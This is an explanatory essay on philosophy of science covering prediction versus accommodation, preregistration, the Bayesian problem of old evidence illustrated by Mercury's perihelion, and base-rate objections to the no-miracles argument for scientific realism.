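The argument works best for people who had no theory at all when they collected their data, which is probably uncommon. A scientist who already believes in the core of a theory has a motive to obtain convenient data even before working out the details. And if an independent group tests a prediction, as when British astronomers tested a theory by a physicist in Berlin, the person with the most to gain isn't the one taking the measurements.

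### Have scientists given predictions more weight?

*The New York Times* reported the results of the 1919 eclipse under the headline "Lights All Askew in the Heavens." J. J. Thomson, then president of the Royal Society, told the paper that nobody could explain Einstein's theory in ordinary language, but that anyone could understand that Einstein had correctly predicted the bending of starlight.

Physicists seem to have reasoned differently. The historian Stephen Brush studied how they assessed general relativity and concluded that they did not give the bending of light extra weight for being a new discovery. He reached similar conclusions about Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space and the revival of the big bang theory. Worrall made the same claim about Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that there should be a bright spot at the center of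 a round object's shadow. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it. But according to Worrall, the French Academy's prize committee paid more attention to Fresnel's explanation of the patterns that light makes when it passes a straight edge, which scientists had long known about.

Brush found one exception, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that similar ones recurred at intervals, left gaps where no known element fitted, and described the elements that should fill them. Chemists then discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, with properties close to those he had described. Brush argued that these successes helped persuade chemists in Britain and America to accept the table. Eric Scerri and Worrall disagree, and think chemists gave at least as much weight to how well the table organized the elements they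 already knew.

Douglas and Magnus consider the matter unresolved, because Mendeleev's table was impressive both in fitting the known elements and in predicting new ones, and it is hard to tell which persuaded people. The publicity that a successful prediction attracts makes this even harder. A chemist who first took the table seriously when gallium was discovered may have looked at it because of the prediction but accepted it because of the sixty or so elements already in it.

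The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) lists many more contributions to these disputes. The disputes are about a few famous cases in the natural sciences, so even if historians agreed on those cases, they could infer little from them about scientists in general.

### What people say when asked

Schindler took a more direct approach and asked 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science what is better evidence for a theory.

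| Answer | Natural scientists (214) | Social scientists (278) | Philosophers (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted by a theory | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena explained by a theory | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| They count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |

Natural scientists who saw a difference favored prediction by almost five to one, but they may not be a majority. With 214 respondents, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 48% to 61%. The respondents were also volunteers, and another 226 people started the survey but did not finish it.

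Schindler suggests that social scientists may value predictions less because reliable ones are hard to make in their field, or may simply undervalue them. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Respondents also weren't asked whether the theorist had used the known phenomena to build the theory. Those who chose prediction may, like Worrall, have been worried about adjustable theories, or may have thought that it matters in itself whether the theory came before the evidence.

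Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested 101 members of the public with a story about two doctors. A patient describes his symptoms to the first doctor, who diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis and predicts that, out of 20 routine tests, numbers 2, 7 and 11 will come back positive. The results match the prediction. The second doctor hears about the same symptoms but sees the test results before diagnosing a different disease, Morinus. Participants rated how probable each disease was and how reliable each doctor was, and explained their answers.

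On average, participants rated the predicted diagnosis as somewhat more probable, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests. They also rated the first doctor as more reliable, a difference that was significant on both tests. But judging by the written explanations of the probability ratings, 59 participants had no preference, 29 preferred the predicted diagnosis and 13 preferred the other one.

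Their reasons resembled the philosophers'. Many who preferred the first doctor said that the prediction showed knowledge or experience, which is close to Maher's argument. Some who preferred the second doctor thought the first had settled on an answer too early and was looking for confirmation. Most of the undecided pointed out that both doctors had the same evidence.

The story gave participants a fairly strong reason to trust the first doctor. There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests out of 20, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. The story gave them less reason to doubt the second doctor's diagnosis, which may have implied the same three results. Another problem, which Strittmatter and colleagues acknowledge, is that each participant saw both doctors, so the first doctor's success may have made the test results seem more meaningful for the second as well. They recommend giving the two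 versions to different people and testing a case where both doctors reach the same diagnosis.

### Preregistration

The dispute has practical consequences in fields where researchers can choose among many ways of analyzing their data. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals and obtained the original result in fewer than half of them. Many psychologists blamed two practices. P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is forming a hypothesis from the data and then presenting it as a prediction. Researchers who do either are passing off an accommodation as a prediction, much like Douglas and Magnus's dishonest scientist.

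The proposed remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. Howson's urn shows that predictions are not the only source of evidence, although some supporters of preregistration write as if they were. Choi argues that weak predictivism gives better reasons for preregistration. On Maher's account, we need to know a researcher's failures as well as successes to judge how reliable their methods are, and a public register makes the failures easier to find. On Mayo's account, we need to know how many chances a claim had to pass. If the team that announced a drug for left-handed men had preregistered its study, readers could have seen that it planned to examine 20 subgroups.

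Choi illustrates Lange's account with a paper that reports 20 coin tosses alternating perfectly between heads and tails. The pattern looks like strong evidence that the next toss will continue it. But if the preregistered plan was for 35 tosses, the authors may have left out the 15 that broke the pattern.

The evidence that preregistration works is mixed. Researchers often depart from their plans, especially on sample size and statistical analysis, and by one estimate nearly half of the plans on a major register never lead to a publication. A prominent 2023 paper credited preregistration and similar practices with producing highly replicable findings, but the journal retracted it after critics pointed out, among other things, that this claim had not been preregistered.

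The evidence is better for Registered Reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. These studies report positive results less often than ordinary ones. If Registered Reports did nothing to reduce flexible analysis or selective publication, the difference would mean that more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies are true and that those studies nearly always detect a real effect. Neither is plausible. The guarantee of publication should also weaken the motive for fraud that worries Dellsén, because researchers can publish even if their predictions fail.

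Worrall's account suggests that preregistration matters most when a hypothesis does not by itself imply a specific result. General relativity implied one particular deflection of starlight, so readers could check the prediction from the theory alone. A hypothesis such as "political views affect how people solve math problems" is compatible with many different results, depending on which groups, problems and measures the researchers choose, so readers need to know which choices were made in advance. Researchers who cannot collect more data can still get part of the benefit of preregistration by building the theory from one part of their data and testing it on the rest, as Penny did, provided nobody has looked at the rest beforehand.

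## Evidence that was known before the theory

In 1915, four years before the eclipse results, Einstein found that general relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. Le Verrier had discovered the drift more than half a century earlier. Astronomers put it at 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century, and Einstein's equations gave 43. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, says that Einstein had heart palpitations when he saw the result, and that nearly all physicists have considered the drift stronger evidence for the theory than the bending of starlight. Yet on the usual Bayesian definition, the drift didn't support the theory, because it was already known.

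### Glymour's argument

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, set out the problem. Let T be general relativity and E the drift. Physicists in 1915 were already certain of E, so P(E) = 1. If E is certain, it is also certain on the assumption that T is true, so P(E given T) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T given E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

E doesn't raise the probability of T, so it doesn't support T. For the same reason, it can't lower the probability of a rival theory that made the drift very unlikely.

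Nobody is ever completely certain of a measurement, but this uncertainty is usually too small to help much. If P(E) is 0.999 and T implies E, learning E raises a prior of 0.1 for T only to 0.1001. A true prediction supports a theory strongly when people didn't expect it, and by 1915 astronomers fully expected Mercury's perihelion to keep drifting.

Glymour's other examples are Copernicus, who argued from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published. The problem is especially serious for theories that are hard to test, since most of the relevant evidence may be old. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, mentions climate models, which scientists check against historical records, and economic theories meant to explain known oddities in how people make choices.

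### Two questions about Mercury

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions. The historical question is how the drift of Mercury's perihelion could raise Einstein's confidence in general relativity in 1915, when he already knew about the drift. The ahistorical question is why the drift is still evidence for the theory now. A physicist who learned about both as a student doesn't become more confident each time she thinks of the drift, but she would still cite it as a reason to believe the theory.

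The ahistorical question also arises for evidence that was new when scientists found it. Physicists are now as certain that the sun bends starlight as they are that Mercury's orbit drifts. If evidence supports a theory only while it can raise the theory's probability, the eclipse observations that showed this bending stopped supporting general relativity once physicists became certain of them.

Ellery Eells suggested that E is evidence for T if E raised T's probability at some time in the past. This works for the eclipse, but for Mercury it depends on the answer to the historical question. Sprenger adds that the proposal doesn't allow for later changes in how strong we think the evidence is.

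### Imagining that we did not know

Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and gets two heads and a tail. To decide whether the coin is fair, people use the probability of that result before the tosses, which is 3/8 if the coin is fair, rather than its probability afterwards, which is 1.

Colin Howson proposed in the 1980s that we assess any evidence E for a theory T by removing E from what we know and asking how much learning it would change our confidence in T. Suppose a physicist in 1915 knows everything her colleagues know except the drift in Mercury's orbit. She gives general relativity a probability of 0.1, and thinks a drift of about the observed size has a probability of 0.01 if the theory is false. Learning of the drift would then raise the theory's probability to 0.92.

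This is a natural answer to the ahistorical question, but it is hard to say what the imaginary physicist believes. Confidence in the drift grew over decades, so there was no definite moment before it was known, as there was before the coin toss. Simon Newcomb recalculated the drift around 1890 and got a substantially higher value than Le Verrier had. Both had kept only the first terms of an infinite series without proving that the rest were negligible, so the whole discrepancy might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle ruled that out in 1912, when he used a different method and got almost the same value as Newcomb.

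Removing E also affects other beliefs. Astronomers searched for Vulcan because they knew about the drift, so it is unclear whether the imaginary physicist knows that the search failed. In other cases, nobody would have thought of T without E. And Glymour objects that scientists confidently judge evidence without studying what people believed before its discovery.

David Christensen suggested keeping our actual beliefs and measuring support differently, as P(T given E) minus P(T given not-E). If T implies E, the second term is 0, so evidence that is nearly certain can still give strong support. But the measure then equals P(T given E), which is close to P(T) whenever E is nearly certain, so the drift of Mercury's orbit would support general relativity no more than the fact that apples fall does. If E is completely certain, the measure also requires dividing by zero.

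Even if these problems have solutions, the approach can't explain the historical fact that Einstein's confidence rose even though he already knew about the drift. Howson has since abandoned the proposal. He now thinks that if probabilities are a person's actual degrees of belief, it is inconsistent to give a known fact a probability below 1.

### Learning what the theory implies

In 1915 Einstein learned that his theory implied the drift in Mercury's orbit. Garber argues that this discovery is what raised his confidence in the theory. But the rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian would have known what general relativity implied as soon as she understood it.

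Garber's solution is to treat "T implies E" as a single statement, X, without analyzing its logical structure. The only special requirement is that anyone who is certain of both T and X must be certain of E. Garber proves that P(X) can then be less than 1, and that learning X can raise the probability of T even when P(E) = 1. He gives an example with these probabilities:

| | T implies E | T does not imply E |
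|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

T starts with a probability of 0.4. Learning that T implies E rules out the right-hand column, and T rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

This shows that learning X can support T, but not that it must. If we change the top row to 0.1 and 0.3, and the bottom row to 0.3 and 0.3, the probability of T still starts at 0.4, but learning X lowers it to 0.25. To solve the problem fully, we have to explain why Einstein's probabilities should have been more like the first set.

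Richard Jeffrey tried to show that learning X, the fact that T implies E, raises T's probability. He assumed, among other things, that T doesn't become less probable when we learn that it implies either E or its denial, without learning which. This assumption has an odd consequence if the two implications are equally likely. Since E is certain, T would have no chance of being true if it implied the denial of E, so the probability of T given that it implies one or the other is half of P(T given X). For this to be no lower than P(T), learning X must at least double T's probability, which is impossible if that probability starts above 0.5. Sprenger also sees no reason why a theory should be more credible merely because it makes a definite claim about E, since such theories take more risks, as Popper stressed.

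### Bringing in the competitors

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed another set of conditions in 2015. They let X mean that T adequately explains E, which needn't involve strict implication, and let Y mean that T's best competitor adequately explains E. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, set out the conditions, which assume that P(E) = 1:

- P(T given X and not-Y) > P(T given not-X and not-Y). If the competitor fails to explain E, T is more probable if it succeeds than if it fails too.
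- P(T given X and not-Y) > P(T given not-X and Y). T is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does.
- P(T given X and Y) > P(T given not-X and Y). If the competitor explains E, T is more probable if it does so as well.
- P(T given X and Y) ≥ P(T given not-X and not-Y). T is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

It follows that P(T given X) > P(T), as long as all four combinations of X and Y are possible. P(T given X) is an average of T's probabilities in the two cases where T explains E, and P(T given not-X) is an average of its probabilities in the other two. T is at least as probable in each of the first two cases as in each of the others, and it is more probable in three of the four comparisons. So the first average is higher, and P(T) lies between the two.

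For Mercury, the competitor was Newton's theory with some unseen matter added. Besides Vulcan, astronomers had considered Hugo von Seeliger's proposal that a ring of matter surrounded the sun. Suppose a physicist in 1915 thought the four cases equally likely, and that general relativity would have these probabilities in each:

| | Competitor explains the drift | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
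| General relativity explains the drift | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| General relativity does not | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Her probability for the theory starts at 0.29. It rises to 0.45 when she learns that the theory explains the drift, and to 0.6 when she also learns that the competitor doesn't.

Eva and Hartmann point out that the conditions don't guarantee this last rise. If we replace the top row with 0.8 and 0.3, all four conditions still hold and the theory's initial probability is 0.34. Learning that the theory alone explains the drift would then lower its probability to 0.3, which makes no sense.

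They propose a simpler account. Let A be the claim that T is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E, and assume only that P(T given A) > P(T given not-A). As a scientist becomes more confident in A, she updates T by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, and

rise in P(T) = [P(T given A) − P(T given not-A)] × [rise in P(A)]

Suppose general relativity has a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. If Einstein's derivation raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

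This fits the history well. Physicists were impressed partly because nobody had found Vulcan, and they would have been less impressed if several good theories had explained the drift. But the condition comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain, because it states that a theory gains from being the only explanation of a known fact without showing why or by how much. Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions have the same weakness. The account also depends on which hypotheses are available, so a theory can gain support because nobody has thought of a better one.

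These accounts address only the historical question, and not every case of it. A scientist may design a theory to explain E, and so know from the start that it does. Garber accepts that the theory's probability doesn't rise in this case, because its initial probability already reflects the evidence. Strevens finds this unsatisfactory, since Darwin designed his theory to explain how species arise and surely deserved credit for succeeding. Garber's answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain how E should affect the theory's initial probability.

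Howson objects more broadly that physicists said Mercury's motion supported general relativity, whereas on Garber's account the support came from the logical fact that the theory implies the drift. Howson notes that a discovery can raise someone's confidence in a theory without being the evidence for it, just as a drug can. His objection is right about the ahistorical question, because everyone now knows that the theory implies the drift, so that fact is old too. But Garber had set that question aside and hoped that some version of the imaginary-belief approach would answer it.

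### Combining the two ideas

Sprenger combines them. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know all the observations or everything the theories imply. With X again meaning that T implies E, he gives conditions under which, for this scientist,

P(T given E and X) > P(T given E)

Suppose, as before, that general relativity has a prior probability of 0.1 and that the drift has a probability of 0.01 if the theory is false. Suppose also that, whether or not the theory is true, there is a 10% chance it will turn out to imply the drift, and that otherwise it makes the drift no more likely than its rivals do. The theory's probability is then 0.55 given the drift alone, and rises to 0.92 given the further discovery that the theory implies the drift.

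This account explains why the derivation mattered, which the other accounts do not. The derivation showed that the theory made the drift certain, while its rivals made it improbable. But Eva and Hartmann doubt that understanding the theories is enough to fix the imaginary scientist's probabilities, because real experts often disagree about how probable a theory makes the data. The account also has the same difficulty as Howson's early proposal in describing what happened in 1915, since Einstein never had the imaginary scientist's beliefs.

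### Likelihoods that do not depend on what anyone knows

James Hawthorne argued in 2005 that Bayesians need two kinds of probability, degrees of belief and degrees of support. A person's degree of belief in a piece of evidence E becomes 1 when they learn E. The likelihood used to measure support stays the same, because it depends only on what the theory implies about E. For example, a fair coin has a 3/8 chance of giving exactly two heads in three tosses, and this is still true after the tosses. Nevin Climenhaga likewise treats probabilities as degrees of support between claims.

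Howson now defends an older version of this idea, objective Bayesianism. On this view, P(E given T) measures how far T and some stated background information support E, and the background needn't include everything we know. To assess the Mercury evidence, we leave the drift out of the background. General relativity then gives the observed drift a probability of about 1, while Newton's theory makes it extremely improbable. The Bayes factor is so large that the prior hardly matters unless it is tiny. Allowing a 1% chance of matter that the Vulcan searches would have missed gave a factor of 40,000, which would raise even a prior of 0.001 to 0.98.

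This is the best answer to the ahistorical question. However long we have known about the drift, it supports general relativity because that theory implies it and Newton's doesn't. This answer also helps with the historical question, because Einstein didn't know how probable his theory made the drift until he did the derivation. But we still need something like Garber's account to describe how his degrees of belief should have changed, because under the rules of probability he counts as having known this all along.

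Howson criticizes Hawthorne for leaving people too free to choose their priors. Someone who followed Popper in giving every general theory a prior of 0 would indeed conclude that the drift of Mercury's perihelion did not support general relativity, but even that person could accept the Bayes factor.

More seriously, Howson treats Newton's theory as the only alternative. Glymour had already objected that leaving out other theories makes the probabilities inconsistent, unless we are certain that one of the listed theories is true. The result also depends on what we include in the background knowledge, and the failed searches for Vulcan make a large difference to it. For Mercury, neither the choice of rivals nor the choice of background changes the verdict much, because Newton's theory gave astronomers a definite figure to compare with the observations. When a theory's rivals are vague, scientists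 have to estimate how probable those rivals make a fact that everyone already knows, and knowing the fact can easily influence the estimate.

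## From predictive success to truth

Mercury's orbit strongly favors general relativity over Newton's theory, but that doesn't settle whether we should believe that general relativity is true and that spacetime really is curved. Scientific realists think that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Their best-known argument, put forward by Hilary Putnam in 1975, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists can use it to calculate the strength of an electron's magnetism correctly to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to see how they could do this if the theory were completely wrong about electrons.

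A theorist can adjust a false theory to fit results that are already known, so the strongest version of the no-miracles argument relies only on novel predictions. Alan Musgrave defended this version in 1988. If a theory has a long record of successful novel predictions, and no rival has a comparable one, we should infer that the theory is at least approximately true.

Jarrett Leplin made the argument stricter in 1997. He counts a result as novel if one could reach the theory without relying on that result, and if no other theory available at the time gave a good reason to expect it. The second condition matters because if two incompatible theories had both predicted the result, at least one would have succeeded by chance, and chance might then explain the other's success too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a rival proposed later would raise the same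 problem. This objection is serious if scientists often fail to think of good rivals.

### Who accepts the argument

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 72% of respondents accepted or leaned toward scientific realism, 15% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 13% gave some other answer. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers warn that the respondents were not a random sample.

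In *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, Beebe and Dellsén asked 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science (HPS) how much they agreed with various statements about science. The table shows the average answers of five groups, on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

| Statement, in brief | Physics | Biology | Psychology | Anthropology | HPS |
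|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our most successful theories are at least approximately true | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| The best explanation of their success is that they depict reality accurately | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Past mistakes should make us skeptical of current theories | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Scientists can do their work without believing that any theory is literally correct | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

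Respondents who agreed with the second statement, a version of the no-miracles argument, were more likely to agree with the first. Opinions about past mistakes had little connection with anything else in the survey.

Physicists disagree about realism, however. Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers (*Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism*) and found that physicists leaned slightly further toward realism than philosophers did. But the physicists fell into five groups, one of which regarded physics mainly as a useful instrument. Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026) surveyed 777 scientists (*Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*) and found that scientists in the fields with the strongest overall support for realism were also the most skeptical about the unobservable things their own theories posit. Scientists who call their theories approximately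 true may therefore mean less by it than realist philosophers do.

### The base-rate objection

Let T be the claim that a theory is approximately true, and S the claim that its predictions succeed. The no-miracles argument relies on P(S given T) being high and P(S given not-T) being low. But as with the disease test, these likelihoods alone don't determine P(T given S). In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, Howson (2013) defends his objection from 2000 that the argument ignores the base rate, which is the proportion of candidate theories that are true.

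Suppose there are 10,000 candidate theories, of which 1% are true. All the true theories succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones. There are then 100 successful true theories and 495 successful false ones, so the probability that a successful theory is true is only 100/595, or about 0.17.

When psychologists ask people about a disease test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the most common answer is that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. Dyck (2023) points out in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* that this is right only if half the population has the disease. Similarly, if half of all candidate theories were true, a successful one would have about a 95% chance of being true. Magnus and Callender suspect that the no-miracles argument appeals to people because they make the same mistake that doctors and others make about medical tests.

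Success still counts in a theory's favor, since it raises the theory's probability from 0.01 to 0.17 in the example. But realists think that successful theories are probably true, and they need a base rate to support that claim. Magnus and Callender argue that this leaves them with a dilemma. If realists have independent grounds for thinking that many current theories are true, they don't need the no-miracles argument. If they have none, they are assuming something that anti-realists deny.

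*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists are defending only well-established theories, not current theories in general. The proportion of true theories may well be higher in this smaller group. But if these theories became well established through their predictive success, we have already counted that success as evidence. If they became well established through other evidence, that evidence may raise their probability, but it then provides support that the no-miracles argument was meant to provide.

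Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the disease calculation assumes random sampling, whereas scientists do not choose theories at random. If they are good at choosing true theories, the theories they choose will be true more often than those in the whole pool. This is a fair point, but better selection doesn't guarantee a high probability. Even if scientists' choices raised the base rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, a successful theory would have a 0.69 probability of being true. If the original rate were 0.0001, the same tenfold increase would give a probability of only about 0.02.

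*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that neglecting a base rate is not a fallacy when nobody can find out what it is, but grants that a legitimate concern about the no-miracles argument remains. Even if the neglect is not a fallacy, not knowing the base rate is no reason to assume that it is high.

Realists such as Stathis Psillos and John Worrall have also questioned whether the argument should be put in terms of probability. They can instead present it as an inference to the best explanation: we should believe that our theories are true because their truth best explains their success. Howson answers that without probabilities, it is hard to say how confident realists are in the theories they believe. Anti-realists also doubt that inference to the best explanation is reliable about unobservable things, so using it to defend realism will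 persuade mainly those who already trust it.

### What a field's record can show

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied to Howson in 2018 that the success rate of a whole field is evidence about the base rate. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains and defends their argument. Suppose we draw a theory from a field at random. The probability that it succeeds is

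P(S) = P(T) × P(S given T) + [1 − P(T)] × P(S given not-T)

We can rearrange this to find the base rate:

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S given not-T)] / [P(S given T) − P(S given not-T)]

Suppose half of the theories that scientists have tested in the field succeeded, and that true theories always succeed while false ones succeed 5% of the time. False theories alone could not have produced so many successes. The base rate of true theories among those tested is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474. Bayes' theorem then gives a successful theory a probability of 0.474/0.5, or about 0.95, of being true.

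This is consistent with Howson's arithmetic. In the example with a base rate of 1%, only 595 of the 10,000 theories succeeded, or about 6%. Dawid and Hartmann point out that someone who observed a success rate of 50% could not keep believing in a base rate of 1% without changing one of the other figures. If 5% of false theories succeed, even a success rate of 10% makes a successful theory slightly more likely to be true than false.

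The result is very sensitive to how often false theories succeed. In the table, half of all theories succeed and true theories always do.

| Share of false theories that succeed | Share of all theories that are true | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Anti-realists can therefore accept the field's record and still deny that its successful theories are probably true, by arguing that false theories often succeed. Nyström says Dawid and Hartmann have shown that the conclusion of the no-miracles argument follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

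It is also hard to find out a field's success rate. Magnus and Callender think it is impossible to count the theories that scientists have considered, or even to take a fair sample. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been, given how it changed over time and how differently people understood it. The theories that scientists in mature fields now accept are not a fair sample, since they were accepted largely because they were successful. Even the false ones among them would therefore have a high success rate.

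Nyström replies that realists don't need an exact figure, because a rough range may be enough to show that a successful theory is probably true. Dawid and Hartmann add that people who disagree about how much the record shows can wait for scientists to test more theories. Waiting helps in a field that tests new theories often, but not in one that has produced only a few testable theories in a century.

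Even with a good count, we would have to decide whether a new theory resembles the old ones. Boge, who criticized Dawid and Hartmann in 2020, imagines a group of somewhat successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. We would hardly expect the same success from an unknown forecaster merely because she also talks about the weather. Nyström answers that without further information we should treat a new theory like a random draw from its field, and that critics need to say what makes it different. But we usually have further information. Most of general relativity's many rivals failed when physicists tested them, although they belonged to the same successful field.

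Boge also notes that many theories in a field contradict one another. Suppose a field's theories fall into ten groups of equal size, and a true theory in one group rules out every theory in the others. At most a tenth of the theories can then be true. If half of all the theories succeed, at least 44% of the false ones must succeed. Nyström accepts this but thinks it undermines only the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, not the use of the field's record to estimate how often the next theory will succeed. He is right, but that assumption matters more to a realist than the estimate does.

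### Being right about what we can observe

A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, whether or not it is right about the unobservable. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at empirically adequate theories and that scientists who accept a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. He calls this view constructive empiricism. A constructive empiricist can use the theory of electrons to design experiments and explain their results while remaining undecided about whether electrons exist.

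Logic favors the more cautious belief. If a theory is true, it is right about everything, including everything observable, so its truth implies its empirical adequacy. A claim can never be more probable than something it implies. However much evidence we collect,

P(T is true given E) ≤ P(T is empirically adequate given E)

Observations also can't help us decide whether an empirically adequate theory is true. Suppose a theory has a 0.1 probability of being true and a 0.1 probability of being empirically adequate but false. It implies a result that would have a probability of 0.05 if the theory were not empirically adequate. The table shows how the theory's probabilities change after one such success, and after a second that is independent of the first if the theory is not adequate.

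| | Before | After one success | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.495 |
| Empirically adequate but false | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.495 |
| Not empirically adequate | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After two successes, the theory is almost certainly empirically adequate, but it is no more likely to be true than to be adequate but false. Each result is certain under both possibilities, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Further successes could not raise the probability that the theory is true above 0.5.

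Realists can answer that van Fraassen's belief in a theory's empirical adequacy also goes far beyond the evidence, because it covers everything observable at any time and place, including events that nobody will ever see. The claim that the theory has been right so far is more probable, so if being less probable were enough reason not to believe something, we should not believe that any theory is empirically adequate. Past observations also can't show whether a theory will always be right about observable things or will fail tomorrow. Magnus and Callender argue that anti-realists in general have no better solution to this problem of induction than realists do, so an argument against belief in unobservable things may also rule out predictions about observable ones.

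This shows that van Fraassen cannot rely on the inequality alone. It doesn't show that inferring unseen things of a familiar kind is as safe as inferring things that nobody could ever see. In both cases, how safe the inference is depends on the priors. A realist who thinks a false theory would be very unlikely to get everything observable right might give "adequate but false" a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1. After two successes, the theory would then have about a 97% probability of being true. But choosing such a low prior comes close to assuming what the no-miracles argument was meant to establish.

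Another realist answer appeals to how scientists combine theories. When chemists call something negatively charged, they expect it to obey the physicists' laws of electric charge, and they use both theories to predict what it will do. If both theories are true, their combination must be true, but if each is merely right about everything observable, their combination may still lead to a false prediction, since the false parts of one may conflict with those of the other. Scientists' habit of combining theories therefore makes more sense if they believe the theories are true.

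The habit of combining theories has limits. Physicists use both general relativity and ordinary quantum theory but don't simply add them together. In general relativity, the geometry of spacetime changes with the matter in it, whereas in ordinary quantum theory it is fixed. This suggests that physicists decide case by case which theories to combine, and that the argument supports belief in charge better than belief in all of current physics.

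The inequality in van Fraassen's favor compares exact truth with exact empirical adequacy, but most realists claim only that theories are approximately true. An approximately true theory can be slightly wrong about what we observe. Newton's theory, for example, was slightly wrong about Mercury, so it is not empirically adequate, but many realists would still call it approximately true. To apply the inequality to approximate truth, van Fraassen would need a notion of approximate adequacy and a way to show that approximate truth implies it.

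### False theories with true predictions

Anti-realists draw a different argument, the pessimistic induction, from the history of science. They argue that because many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. Larry Laudan suggested in 1981 that for every highly successful past theory we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen that we now think don't. If the same proportion holds today, a successful theory has only about a 1 in 7 chance of being true.

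Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that this argument neglects base rates as well. In the example with 10,000 candidate theories, only 5% of false theories succeeded, yet 495 of the 595 successful theories, or 83%, were false. That is close to Laudan's six in seven. So Laudan's figure, if correct, could mean that true theories used to be rare, rather than that success is a poor sign of truth. If half of today's candidates are true, and true and false theories succeed at the same rates as in the example, about 95% of today's successful theories are true. But realists would then have to explain why scientists now propose true theories so much more often than they used to.

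Realists also reply that many of the theories on Laudan's list never made successful novel predictions. This deals with some of his examples but not all:

- **The ether.** Fresnel, whose theory correctly implied the bright spot in a round object's shadow, thought that light was a vibration in the ether.
- **Caloric.** Many scientists once thought that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. Laplace used this idea to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which had come out too low. The true speed was already known, but nobody had introduced caloric to explain sound.
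- **Kepler's early cosmology.** In 1596 Kepler proposed that God had spaced the planets so that the five regular solids, such as the cube, would fit between their spheres. Critics of realism argue that false claims in the same book led to true novel predictions.
- **Ptolemaic astronomy.** Carman and Díez argue that Ptolemy's Earth-centered theory also had novel successes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites some false assumptions that Adams and Le Verrier used to predict Neptune's position. These cases show that a theory can make successful novel predictions without being true as a whole. They don't show how often false theories do so, because critics look for false theories that succeeded and nobody has counted those that failed. Five successes would be alarming if only twenty false theories had been tested, but not if two thousand had.

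### Keeping the parts that worked

Many realists now defend only parts of successful theories. On this view, called selective realism, a successful novel prediction supports the parts of the theory responsible for it, and later scientists usually keep those parts. Psillos applied this view to theories of caloric and the ether in 1999.

Laplace's calculation shows how the reply works. When a sound wave compresses air, the air heats up, and the heat has no time to escape before the air expands again. The heated air springs back more strongly, so sound travels faster than Newton had calculated. Laplace described the heating as a release of caloric, but his calculation depends on the heat having no time to escape, which physicists still accept, and not on what heat is made of.

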